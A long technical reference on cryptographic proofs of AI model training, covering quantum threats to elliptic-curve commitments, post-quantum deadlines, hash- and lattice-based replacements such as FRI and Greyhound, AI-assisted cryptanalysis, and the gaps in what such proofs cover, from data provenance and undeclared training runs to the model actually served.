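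Either attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, assuming an error in about one of every thousand physical operations. Ninety million steps is about $2^{26}$, whereas an ordinary computer would need around $2^{127}$. The researchers kept their circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof about them.

In July 2026 a preprint from four Chinese institutions reduced the requirement to 835 logical qubits, but with many more Toffoli gates. A smaller machine would therefore have to run longer without a fatal error.

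The elliptic curves in proofs of training are about the same size as secp256k1, but many have a different structure. Renz expects attacks on BN254 and BLS12-381, two curves popular for KZG commitments, to need broadly similar resources, with a larger machine for BLS12-381. This estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody has worked out an optimised attack for either curve.

Existing hardware is far from these figures. In a *Nature* paper published online in late 2025, the company QuEra demonstrated up to 96 logical qubits on a system of 448 atoms. That is fewer than five atoms per logical qubit, while Babbush and colleagues assume roughly 400 physical qubits for each. QuEra's error-correcting code had distance 4, so it can correct any single error but not every pair of errors.

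An attack needs much stronger protection against errors. At an error rate of one in a million per operation, a run of 90 million operations would average about 90 errors and almost certainly fail. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* therefore warns against measuring progress by the number of logical qubits alone. It declines to name a year in which the attack will become possible, but considers it plausible that this will happen while systems deployed in 2026 are still in use.

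### Official deadlines

Governments have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography without waiting for agreement on when a suitable quantum computer will exist.

| Authority | Milestones |
|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards institute (draft) | Discourage public-key algorithms with 112 bits of security after 2030, and ban all quantum-vulnerable ones after 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Complete a survey of systems and a plan by 2028, the most urgent changes by 2031 and the whole migration by 2035 |
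| European Union | Move high-risk systems by 2030 and medium-risk systems by 2035 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Move the most important systems to new key-exchange methods by 2030 and new signatures by 2031, and finish by 2035 |

*Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* gives the dates for NIST, the UK and the EU, and Matishak and Martin give those in the executive order. US national security systems have earlier deadlines. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions one on 1 January 2027 under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms.

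NIST may soon change its dates for retiring quantum-vulnerable standards. On 3 December 2026 it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems (NIST, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the standards.

These timetables mainly cover encryption and digital signatures. A developer could comply with all of them and still publish proofs of training that rely on discrete logarithms. Regulators who accept such proofs could set their own deadline for refusing them. The hash function SHA-1 is a precedent. NIST began to phase it out in 2011, but many websites kept using it until browser makers stopped accepting certificates that relied on it.

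Renz estimates that replacing a deeply embedded proof system takes three to five years on blockchains, where many independent parties have to agree. An auditor and a few developers could probably move faster, but they would still have to specify, program and check a new system.

### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

Quantum computers are only one reason for the new urgency. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, citing recent discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, that affect some cryptography now in use. In a separate statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that US leaders had "further accelerated" a migration already under way. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed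 the government's call the same day.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement. Each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing models that the company had not released. These are mathematical flaws, unlike the programming errors that OtterSec found. The companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers Anthropic released in November.

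Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Google has also set an early deadline. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), it announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. These authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of any site whose certificate depends on such a key. Google cites "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks" but does not mention the AI companies' findings, so readers cannot tell from the announcement which algorithms those findings concern.

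Official guidance does not settle the matter either. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

As of 5 December 2026, neither the companies nor the government had said which algorithms were affected, how much computation an attack would take, or whether it would need a quantum computer. The NSA describes the discoveries as a threat "alongside" the existing concerns about quantum computing, which does not settle the last question.

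Nobody outside the group with access can therefore tell whether the discoveries affect any published proof of training. The missing dates matter as well as the missing names, because a dated proof is good evidence only if it was made before there was a practical way to forge it, and the companies say these weaknesses "have always existed".

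## Hash-based and lattice-based replacements

Developers who want proofs of training that resist quantum attacks can base them on hash functions or lattices instead of discrete logarithms. Xia and colleagues call hash-based proof systems "plausibly post-quantum" and lattice-based ones an emerging alternative. Most provers for large models instead combine sumchecks with Hyrax or a version of KZG, both of which Shor's algorithm would break.

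### Testing a table with an error-correcting code

Hash-based commitments such as FRI combine a Merkle tree with an error-correcting code, which encodes data redundantly so that the encodings of any two different messages differ in many places. In FRI, the extra polynomial values form a Reed–Solomon code.

The weights $(2, 1, 3, 2)$ from the sumcheck example give the polynomial $f(X) = 2 + X + 3X^2 + 2X^3$. Its values at eight points, modulo 97, are:

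| $X$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 4 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(X)$ | 8 | 2 | 32 | 93 | 86 | 69 | 85 | 15 |

Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at no more than three points. Changing a single weight therefore changes at least five of the eight values, so an auditor who checks a few random positions has a good chance of noticing.

The auditor also has to make sure that the committed values come from such a polynomial at all. FRI does this by repeatedly halving the polynomial. One round goes like this:

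1. The developer builds a Merkle tree over the eight values and sends the root.
2. The auditor sends a random number, say 5. The developer separates the even and odd powers, $f(X) = (2 + 3X^2) + X(1 + 2X^2)$, and combines the two halves into a shorter polynomial, $(2 + 3Y) + 5(1 + 2Y) = 7 + 13Y$, which it sends.
3. The auditor picks a random pair of opposite points, say 2 and −2, and the developer opens the values 32 and 93. Modulo 97, 93 is the same as −4.
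4. The auditor recovers the even half, $(32 - 4)/2 = 14$, and the odd half, $(32 + 4)/4 = 9$. It checks that $14 + 5 \cdot 9 = 59$ equals $7 + 13Y$ at $Y = 2^2 = 4$, which it does.

For a polynomial with a billion coefficients, the developer repeats the halving up to 30 times, with a new Merkle tree each time, and the auditor checks many pairs. A developer who corrupted one value in a billion would probably pass, but this is harmless because the remaining values still commit the developer to one polynomial.

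To prove that $f(z) = y$, the developer divides $f(X) - y$ by $X - z$, as in a KZG commitment. The auditor can compute the quotient's value at any position the developer opens, so they run the test on the quotient. If the claim is false, the quotient's values are far from those of any suitable polynomial. Related schemes handle polynomials in several variables, which sumchecks need.

The opened values reveal something about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version adds random coefficients to the polynomial. The hash inputs must also include random numbers, or anyone could test guesses about the data. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones.

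### How many positions to check

Suppose the committed values differ from those of every suitable polynomial in at least a fraction $\delta$ of the positions. If the halving preserves this distance, a random check misses the problem with probability of about $1 - \delta$ at most, and $s$ checks all miss it with probability

$$(1 - \delta)^s$$

A larger $\delta$ means fewer checks and a shorter proof. But the halving step combines two lists of values, and two bad lists could combine into a good one. Designers need to know that the auditor's random number will almost never cause this.

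In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson and four colleagues proved that such repairs are rare for $\delta$ up to $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the number of coefficients divided by the number of listed values, or $4/8 = 1/2$ in the example. They conjectured that repairs stay rare almost up to $1 - \rho$, and many designers set their parameters based on that conjecture. With $\rho = 1/2$, reaching an error of $2^{-128}$ takes about 256 checks under the proven bound and about 128 under the conjecture. Relying on the conjecture roughly halves the proof's size, because each check requires several Merkle openings.

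In November 2025 Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, and separately Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, refuted the conjecture in its strongest form. Their counterexamples have $\delta$ very close to $1 - \rho$. They did not lead to forged proofs, and they do not rule out a weaker conjecture limited to smaller $\delta$. The same month, Rohan Goyal and Venkatesan Guruswami proved that repairs are rare almost up to $1 - \rho$ if the evaluation points are random. Practical provers use regularly spaced points instead, which make calculation much faster.

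The 2013 catalogue by Benger and colleagues does not list this conjecture, and it would not fit there, because the catalogue covers problems whose solutions nobody can find quickly. The conjecture concerns which lists of numbers exist, so its truth does not depend on an attacker's computing power. A developer who prefers not to depend on it can use the proven bound and accept a longer proof.

### What quantum computers do to hashing

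Hash functions have no period for Shor's algorithm to find, but Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm speeds up any search. Suppose an attacker wants one particular input out of four. The quantum computer starts with an amplitude of $1/2$ on each. One step flips the wanted amplitude to $-1/2$, which lowers the average to $1/4$, and then reflects every amplitude about this average. The three unwanted amplitudes become 0 and the wanted one becomes 1, so a measurement always returns the wanted input. For $N$ inputs, the algorithm takes about $\tfrac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ steps, while an ordinary search needs about $N/2$.

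Grover's algorithm matters most for non-interactive proofs, where a dishonest developer can privately try many transcripts. If each false transcript passes verification with probability $2^{-128}$, an ordinary computer needs about $2^{128}$ attempts to find one that passes, while Grover's algorithm needs about $2^{64}$ steps. Doubling the number of random checks lowers the probability to $2^{-256}$, which raises the number of steps for Grover's algorithm to about $2^{128}$.

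Even $2^{64}$ steps would take a long time, because they have to run one after another. A quantum computer that performed a million steps a second would need about 585,000 years. Dividing the search among a million such machines would make it only a thousand times faster, so it would still take about 585 years.

Collisions are a separate threat, because they would let a developer swap documents in a Merkle tree. In 1998 Brassard, Høyer and Tapp described a quantum algorithm that finds a collision in a 256-bit hash function with about $2^{85}$ evaluations, compared with $2^{128}$ on an ordinary computer. The algorithm has to store about $2^{85}$ values, so it may never be the better method in practice.

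Showing that no cleverer quantum attack exists takes a separate proof. The usual security argument in the random-oracle model reads the inputs that the attacker sends to the oracle. A quantum attacker can send a superposition of all possible inputs at once, and reading it would disturb the attack. In 2019 Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner solved this problem for Micali's proofs, the non-interactive version of Kilian's protocol. They proved that an attacker who makes $t$ queries in superposition succeeds with probability at most on the order of

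$$t^2 \varepsilon + \frac{t^3}{2^{\lambda}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the random checks miss a false statement and $\lambda$ is the length of a hash value in bits. The term $t^2\varepsilon$ reflects Grover's algorithm and the other term reflects collisions. With $t = 2^{64}$, $\varepsilon = 2^{-256}$ and $\lambda = 256$, they come to $2^{-128}$ and $2^{-64}$.

Chiesa and colleagues also showed that Micali's proofs remain zero-knowledge and knowledge-sound against quantum attackers. They extended the soundness result to multi-round protocols with round-by-round soundness, a class that includes many practical hash-based systems. The theorem relies on no unproved computational assumption, but it treats the hash function as a random oracle, so it doesn't rule out failures like the one Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found.

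### Commitments from short vectors

Hash-based proofs tend to be long, and two Merkle roots cannot be combined into a commitment to the sum of their data. Lattice commitments can be added together and rest on the short integer solution problem, SIS (entry 98). To commit to a list of small numbers $s$, the developer multiplies it by a public random matrix:

$$u = A s \bmod q$$

As a small example, let $q = 97$ and let $A$ have the single row $(17, 42, 58, 75)$. The lists $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ both have the commitment $75$, since $17 + 58 = 75$. Their difference, $(1, 0, 1, -1)$, is a short nonzero vector that $A$ maps to zero, which is a solution to SIS. So anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can solve SIS.

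The numbers have to be small, because otherwise the problem is easy. The vector $(42, -17, 0, 0)$ also gives zero, since $17 \cdot 42 - 42 \cdot 17 = 0$, and anyone can write down vectors like this for a matrix of any size. Weights are not always small, so the developer first splits each one into binary digits. The developer also includes enough small random numbers to hide the list.

A matrix for a billion digits would be enormous and slow to use. The module version of the problem, Module-SIS, replaces each number with a polynomial of degree below $d$ and applies the rule $X^d = -1$, where $d$ is a power of two. For $d = 2$, multiplying $1 + X$ by $3 + 5X$ gives $3 + 8X + 5X^2 = -2 + 8X$. Multiplying the list $(1, 1)$ by the matrix with rows $(3, -5)$ and $(5, 3)$ gives the same coefficients, $-2$ and $8$, so storing 3 and 5 is enough to reconstruct all four matrix entries. With $d = 256$,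 256 numbers replace 65,536, and fast methods for multiplying polynomials save further time. Cryptographers call lattices with such patterns structured, and relying on them requires the assumption that the patterns don't help an attacker.

### Greyhound and lattice folding

*Greyhound*, by Nguyen and Seiler, presents a polynomial commitment scheme that is based on Module-SIS and needs no trusted setup. Like Hyrax, the scheme arranges the data as a matrix. It commits to each column, then commits to the list of column commitments, so the final commitment is short.

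Hyrax lets the auditor multiply commitments by any numbers it likes. With lattices this would make the hidden vectors too long, so Greyhound uses the random point and the small multipliers separately. Take the weights in rows $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ again, with the point $(5, 3)$, and leave out the binary digits:

1. The point gives the rows the multipliers −4 and 5. The developer applies them to each column and states the results, 7 and 6.
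2. The auditor applies the column multipliers, −2 and 3, and checks that $-2 \cdot 7 + 3 \cdot 6 = 4$, the claimed value of $W(5,3)$.
3. The auditor picks small random multipliers for the columns, say 1 and −1. The developer combines the columns $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 2)$ into $(1, 1)$ and sends this.
4. The auditor checks that $(1, 1)$ is short and matches the commitments. It also checks that the row multipliers turn it into $-4 + 5 = 1$, the same as $7 - 6$.

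Sending all this would take space that grows with the square root of the table's size. Greyhound commits to the numbers from step 1 instead of revealing them, and then uses LaBRADOR, a lattice proof system from 2023, to show that the developer holds short vectors that pass the auditor's checks. Nguyen and Seiler compare the resulting openings with earlier schemes at a security level of about 128 bits:

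| Scheme | Built from | Opening, $2^{26}$ coefficients | Opening, $2^{30}$ coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound | Lattices | 46 KB | 53 KB |
| FRI | Hashes | 740 KB | Out of memory |
| Ligero | Hashes | 7.3 MB | 28.6 MB |
| Brakedown | Hashes | 49 MB | 182 MB |
| SLAP | Lattices | Not given | 785 MB |

The figure for FRI was measured with $2^{25}$ coefficients. Newer hash-based schemes, such as STIR and WHIR, need fewer checks and have shorter proofs than FRI, so the gap has since narrowed.

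For a polynomial with $2^{30}$ coefficients, about as many as a small language model has weights, Greyhound took 132 seconds to commit, 41 seconds to prove an opening and 2.8 seconds to check it, all on one processor core. The Hyrax-style commitments in *zkLLMPoT* take a similar time to compute per billion parameters. The comparison is loose because the basic Greyhound commitment uses no randomness and so does not hide the weights. A proof of training would need a hiding version and a zero-knowledge opening.

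Lattice commitments could also help with long training runs. In a folding scheme, the developer merges the claim about each step into a running claim and proves only the final one. This takes less computation than proving at every step that it checked the previous proof. Commitments that can be added suit folding because the developer can multiply the running vector by a random number, add the new vector, and do the same with the commitments.

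In lattice-based folding, the vectors grow with each merge. If all entries start as 0 or 1 and the multiplier is always 3, an entry can reach 88,573 after ten merges. After enough merges, the vectors are too long for SIS to be hard. LatticeFold, which Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen published in 2024, splits the merged vector into small digits after each merge and proves that the digits are small. LatticeFold+ and Neo, both from 2025, made this proof more efficient. None of the proof-of-training systems whose commitment schemes are clear uses lattice folding.

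### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. An internal research version of its model Claude found the results. One describes the quantum algorithm for structured lattices mentioned at the start of this reference. The other three support the security of lattice-based cryptography, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

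The algorithm applies to lattices made of polynomials with the rule $X^n = -1$, where $n$ is a power of two. The degree $n$ plays the same role as $d$ in Module-SIS, and the rank $k$ is the number of polynomial components. CIRG, the outside group of cryptographers that Anthropic briefed two weeks earlier, gives the running time as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows slightly faster than any fixed power of $n$. If an attack took exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, doubling the degree $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. An attack that took $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Anthropic's algorithm has such large constants that it has an advantage only at degrees far beyond those in use.

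Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures, keep the degree at 256 and gain security by increasing the rank. This protects them because the algorithm slows sharply as the rank grows. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson calls the rank the most important new detail and says the effect on encryption "might strongly depend" on whether someone can improve how the algorithm scales with rank.

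Before the paper came out, Aaronson had concluded that structured versions of the learning-with-errors problem (LWE) could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He had long asked why standards bodies did not accept larger keys in exchange for unstructured lattices. Ryan recommends no immediate change for users of the standards. The two positions are compatible because Aaronson was writing about how hard the problems are as they grow, and Ryan about particular sizes.

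CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the cost of breaking real systems. It recommends the following:

- Continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, because older systems would fall to far smaller quantum computers.
- Use the highest security level that each application can support.
- Combine schemes that have different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that a failed scheme is quick to replace.
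- Standardise a wider variety of schemes, even at some cost in efficiency.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the models searched, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

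Structured lattices also face new attacks that run on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that lists ChatGPT as its author, uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack some versions of structured LWE. In theory, the attack beats established methods, but only for problems of astronomical size.

Greyhound uses the same family of polynomials as the standards, but the new speed-up does not obviously apply to it. CIRG named versions of LWE in its statement rather than Module-SIS, which Greyhound relies on, and Greyhound keeps the degree small. A cautious designer could use plain SIS, which has the worst-case guarantee described earlier, but would lose the fast multiplication that makes Greyhound practical.

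### How young assumptions have fared

SIS dates from 1996 and LWE from 2005, so both are much younger than the study of factoring. Newer assumptions have a worse record.

SIKE was an encryption scheme based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. The 2013 catalogue doesn't include isogenies. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying idea in 2011, and NIST moved SIKE into a further round of its competition in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour. The security company QNu Labs says the attack ran on a laptop. It exploited extra points that SIKE's users had to publish. The general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves is still hard, as far as anyone knows.

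HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme from 2022. An attacker sees a disguised description of a simple, well-known lattice and must recover the transformation that disguised it. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its search for additional signatures in May 2026, and HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them. In July, Anthropic published a better key-recovery attack on HAWK, which a researcher had developed with the model Mythos Preview and shared with HAWK's designers in June.

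The attack uses a symmetry, a way of mapping HAWK's lattice onto itself. CyberScoop reports that this halves a key's effective strength, so keys would have to be twice as large for the same security. The smallest version, HAWK-256, exists only as a challenge for cryptanalysts, while HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 were meant for use. The security company Keyfactor reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. QNu Labs puts the computing cost of the research at roughly $100,000 and notes that the researcher was not a lattice specialist.

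Nguyen and Seiler recount that several earlier lattice-based polynomial commitments relied on a new knowledge assumption to show that a developer knew the committed polynomial. Other researchers broke that assumption, first with classical algorithms and then with quantum ones. Greyhound avoids the assumption by proving knowledge with an interactive protocol and the random oracle.

A scheme can be insecure even if the assumption behind it is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, most of them lattice-based. All eight failures were in the constructions themselves and did not break the underlying assumptions. One of the constructions was a commitment that its owner could open to any message, so a proof of training that used it would have guaranteed nothing about the data.

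On 31 July 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have threatened unstructured lattices as well. Keyfactor reports that about two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution.

SIKE, HAWK and the broken knowledge assumption each added structure to an older problem, such as extra published points or a convenient symmetry, and attackers exploited that structure. Plain SIS and collision-resistant hashing have less of it to exploit. This is a reason to prefer hash-based proofs for records that must last for decades, even though the proofs are longer.

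### Changing the commitment in a proof of training

The system by Garg and colleagues already uses a plausibly post-quantum commitment, FRI with Merkle trees. *SUMMER* also uses Merkle trees, and its commitment would be plausibly post-quantum too if it relies on no other kind. Neither system proves the training of a large language model.

Renz's preprint distinguishes between replaceable and built-in commitments, and *zkDL*, VeriLoRA and *zkLLMPoT* partly fit both categories. A developer could keep their sumchecks and lookups, but would have to replace both Hyrax and its opening method.

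The numbers could then change too. Elliptic curves force these systems to calculate modulo a prime of about 255 bits, whereas Xia and colleagues describe recent systems that use numbers of 31 to 64 bits. Smaller numbers are faster to work with, but they make cheating easier. With a 64-bit prime, the error bound for the largest lookup in *zkLLMPoT* would rise from $2^{-220}$ to

$$2^{23} \cdot 2^{12} / 2^{64} = 2^{-29}$$

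Designers solve this by keeping the data in small numbers and drawing the auditor's random challenges from a much larger number system.

Committing could also take longer. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that needs 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to $2^{28}$ numbers and prove one opening. At that rate, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would take more than three hours. VeriLoRA needs less than ten minutes even for a 13-billion-parameter model, but it runs on a graphics processor.

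In ZKAudit, the hashes that commit to the data and weights could stay, and only the KZG commitments inside the proof would need replacing. Replacing them would remove the need for a trusted setup but make the proofs longer.

Kaizen would be harder to convert. Each of its proofs includes verification of the previous one, so a new commitment scheme would change the computation that every later proof must cover. Kaizen also relies on merging commitments for speed, which Merkle trees do not allow. If its current commitment scheme turns out to depend on discrete logarithms, a lattice commitment with folding would be the closest substitute.

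## What stays outside the proved statement

Suppose a regulator receives a valid proof that a developer trained a committed model on a committed dataset by a declared procedure. Nobody has broken the proof's cryptographic assumptions, and the software has no Fiat–Shamir errors. The regulator still does not know where the data came from, what else the developer trained, or which model is answering the public's questions. A stronger assumption would not help, because the relation being proved does not cover these facts. Establishing them requires extending the relation or supplying other evidence.

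### Where the data came from

A commitment fixes the files but does not show where they came from. A developer could label a pirated book "licensed", commit to it, and then prove truthfully that it trained on the committed data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit has a related weakness. It does not protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training examples.

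One remedy is to check every record against a list that somebody else has committed to. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, imagines a bank that suspects a company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank cannot simply hand its records to an auditor, because that might itself breach European data protection law. Sharma's protocol has three stages:

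1. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training.
2. The company commits to its training data and proves that it carried out each training step correctly.
3. For every training record, the auditor checks a proof that the record is, or is not, on the bank's list. The auditor never sees the record.

The third stage uses zero-knowledge sets, a tool by Micali, Rabin and Kilian for proving whether something belongs to a committed set. Each check takes 4.5 milliseconds and produces a 20 KB proof. Checking a billion documents one after another would take 52 days and produce 20 TB of proofs.

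The same check can require every record to be on the list, which suits a developer with licensed data, or require that no record be on it, which suits the bank. The second rule is easier to evade, because changing one digit of a stolen record makes it no longer match the list.

Sharma's protocol covers only linear and logistic regression. It uses one commitment to the data for the training proof and another for the list check, but does not prove that both are to the same data, so a dishonest company could train on one dataset and submit another for checking. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

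Even a complete check is only as reliable as the list it uses. Allen and colleagues make this point about blockchain oracles, which are services that fetch outside data. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a publisher's signature on a file shows that the publisher released it, but not that the publisher owned the rights.

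A regulator can also ask questions about the data after training. In ZKAudit, the regulator and the developer agree on a function, such as a search for a copyrighted passage. The developer runs it on the committed data and proves the answer is correct. A search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase or a translation, so the guarantee depends on how well the function captures what the regulator wants to know.

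### Training runs that nobody declared

A developer could do ten training runs and prove only the one that followed the rules. It might use the models from the other nine internally or sell them under another name.

A hidden run can also influence the declared one. The declared run might start from weights that the developer had already trained on unlicensed books, or its dataset might contain text written by a model trained on them. ZKAudit limits the first by requiring the run to start from random weights or a public model. Ruling out the second requires knowing where the data came from.

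A regulator needs evidence about computers to rule out hidden runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from showing that there is no undeclared work. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors must account for all the computing in the data centres they know about and establish that nobody is hiding a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

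The first part resembles bookkeeping. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 900,000 chip-days of computing in 90 days. If the declared training runs and other services account for 800,000 of them, the operator has to explain the other 100,000. Some chips may have been idle or broken, so Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing was actually done. They list several unsolved problems, including how to predict the power use of a given AI workload.

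A developer might also split a secret run into many small jobs that look harmless. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that inspectors would not need to examine every small job to catch this. If a secret run consists of a thousand jobs and inspectors examine a random 1% of all jobs, the chance that they miss every one is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

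or about one in 23,000. This assumes that inspectors would recognise a piece of a training run when they saw one. It also works only in data centres they know about. To find the others, governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on whistleblowers and intelligence services.

### The model behind the service

Users see a model's answers but not its weights. Xia and colleagues note that a provider may serve a smaller model than it advertises, or one with more coarsely rounded weights, because both are cheaper to run. A proof of training for the advertised model would still be valid.

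The direct remedy is a proof of inference, which shows that a given answer came from the committed model. This proof must use the same commitment as the proof of training, so ZKAudit recomputes the hash of the weights inside each later proof. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Another proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but for models with at most 270 million parameters. The vendor of Attestable reports a far higher speed, 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

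Instead of proving every answer, a provider could commit to all its answers as it gives them and let the regulator choose some at random to be proved afterwards. If a tenth of the answers came from a cheaper model, a sample of 50 would have only a 0.5% chance of missing them all. But sampling would probably miss a provider that switched models for one important customer. The provider may also run the model with filters and hidden instructions, which the proof covers only if the relation includes them.

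Comparing hashes takes much less computation. Harack and colleagues describe a "model fingerprint", a commitment that lets inspectors recognise a model later. But someone trustworthy must be able to see which weights the service has loaded. Changing a single weight also produces a different hash, so inspectors cannot tell from a mismatch whether the service is running a slightly rounded copy or another model altogether. Fingerprints that also match near-copies would solve this, but they must still work when a developer tries to make two similar models look different.

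### Floating-point training and fixed-point proofs

A developer who trains in floating-point arithmetic and then repeats the run in fixed-point arithmetic for the proof gets two slightly different models. The proof covers only the fixed-point model, so it doesn't apply to the deployed model if the developer deploys the floating-point one.

The simplest solution is to deploy the same model that the proof covers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained models in fixed-point arithmetic and lost little or no accuracy on image classification and simple recommendation tasks. Rounding to the nearest unit instead of rounding down improved accuracy by up to 11%. However, greater precision makes proving slower. Their system proved a training step on one image in 47.5 seconds with units of 1/4,096 and in 328 seconds with units of 1/32,768.

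Another solution is to keep floating-point arithmetic and have an auditor repeat the training exactly. This is difficult because different chips add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Over millions of operations, such differences lead to visibly different models.

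Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to remove the differences. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the network, which eliminates most discrepancies. Some remain because two chips can land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The full procedure therefore includes a record of how the trainer rounded:

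1. The trainer notes whether it rounded up or down whenever a value was close enough to a boundary to cause trouble.
2. At regular intervals it hashes the weights, and it combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
3. The auditor repeats the run on its own chips, follows the trainer's notes in the doubtful cases, and builds a second tree.
4. If the two roots differ, the trainer and the auditor compare hashes down the tree until they find the first interval where their weights diverge. A judge then has to repeat only that interval.

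The search takes about 20 comparisons with a million saved points. Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip when training an image model with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For a VGG-11-type network, the trainer and the auditor each needed seconds per step, compared with 22 minutes in the Kaizen preprint.

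The auditor must receive the data and the weights, which a zero-knowledge proof avoids. The client must also trust the auditor, but can hire several and needs only one of them to be honest. The notes on rounding take up about 20 MB per step for the language model, or 2 TB for 100,000 steps. The method does not yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models.

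A dishonest trainer could try to influence the trained model through its rounding notes. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk, because the auditor had to follow a note instead of its own calculation only about 20 to 25 times per step, and any model produced this way would still come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### When the proved program is wrong

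A proof that a program produced a certain output is useful only if the program does what its users think it does. Google accidentally demonstrated this in March 2026, when it published a zero-knowledge proof to support its estimate of the quantum computing needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company wanted to let others verify the estimate without giving attackers a guide.

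Google kept secret a quantum circuit for adding two points on an elliptic curve, a calculation that Shor's algorithm repeats many times. A public program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the results, and counted the qubits and gates. The proof showed that the program had run on some hidden circuit and had confirmed that its size was within certain limits.

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures, without having discovered a better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the program contained several faults in its handling of memory and in its logic. Google's own verification software accepted the false figures:

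| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

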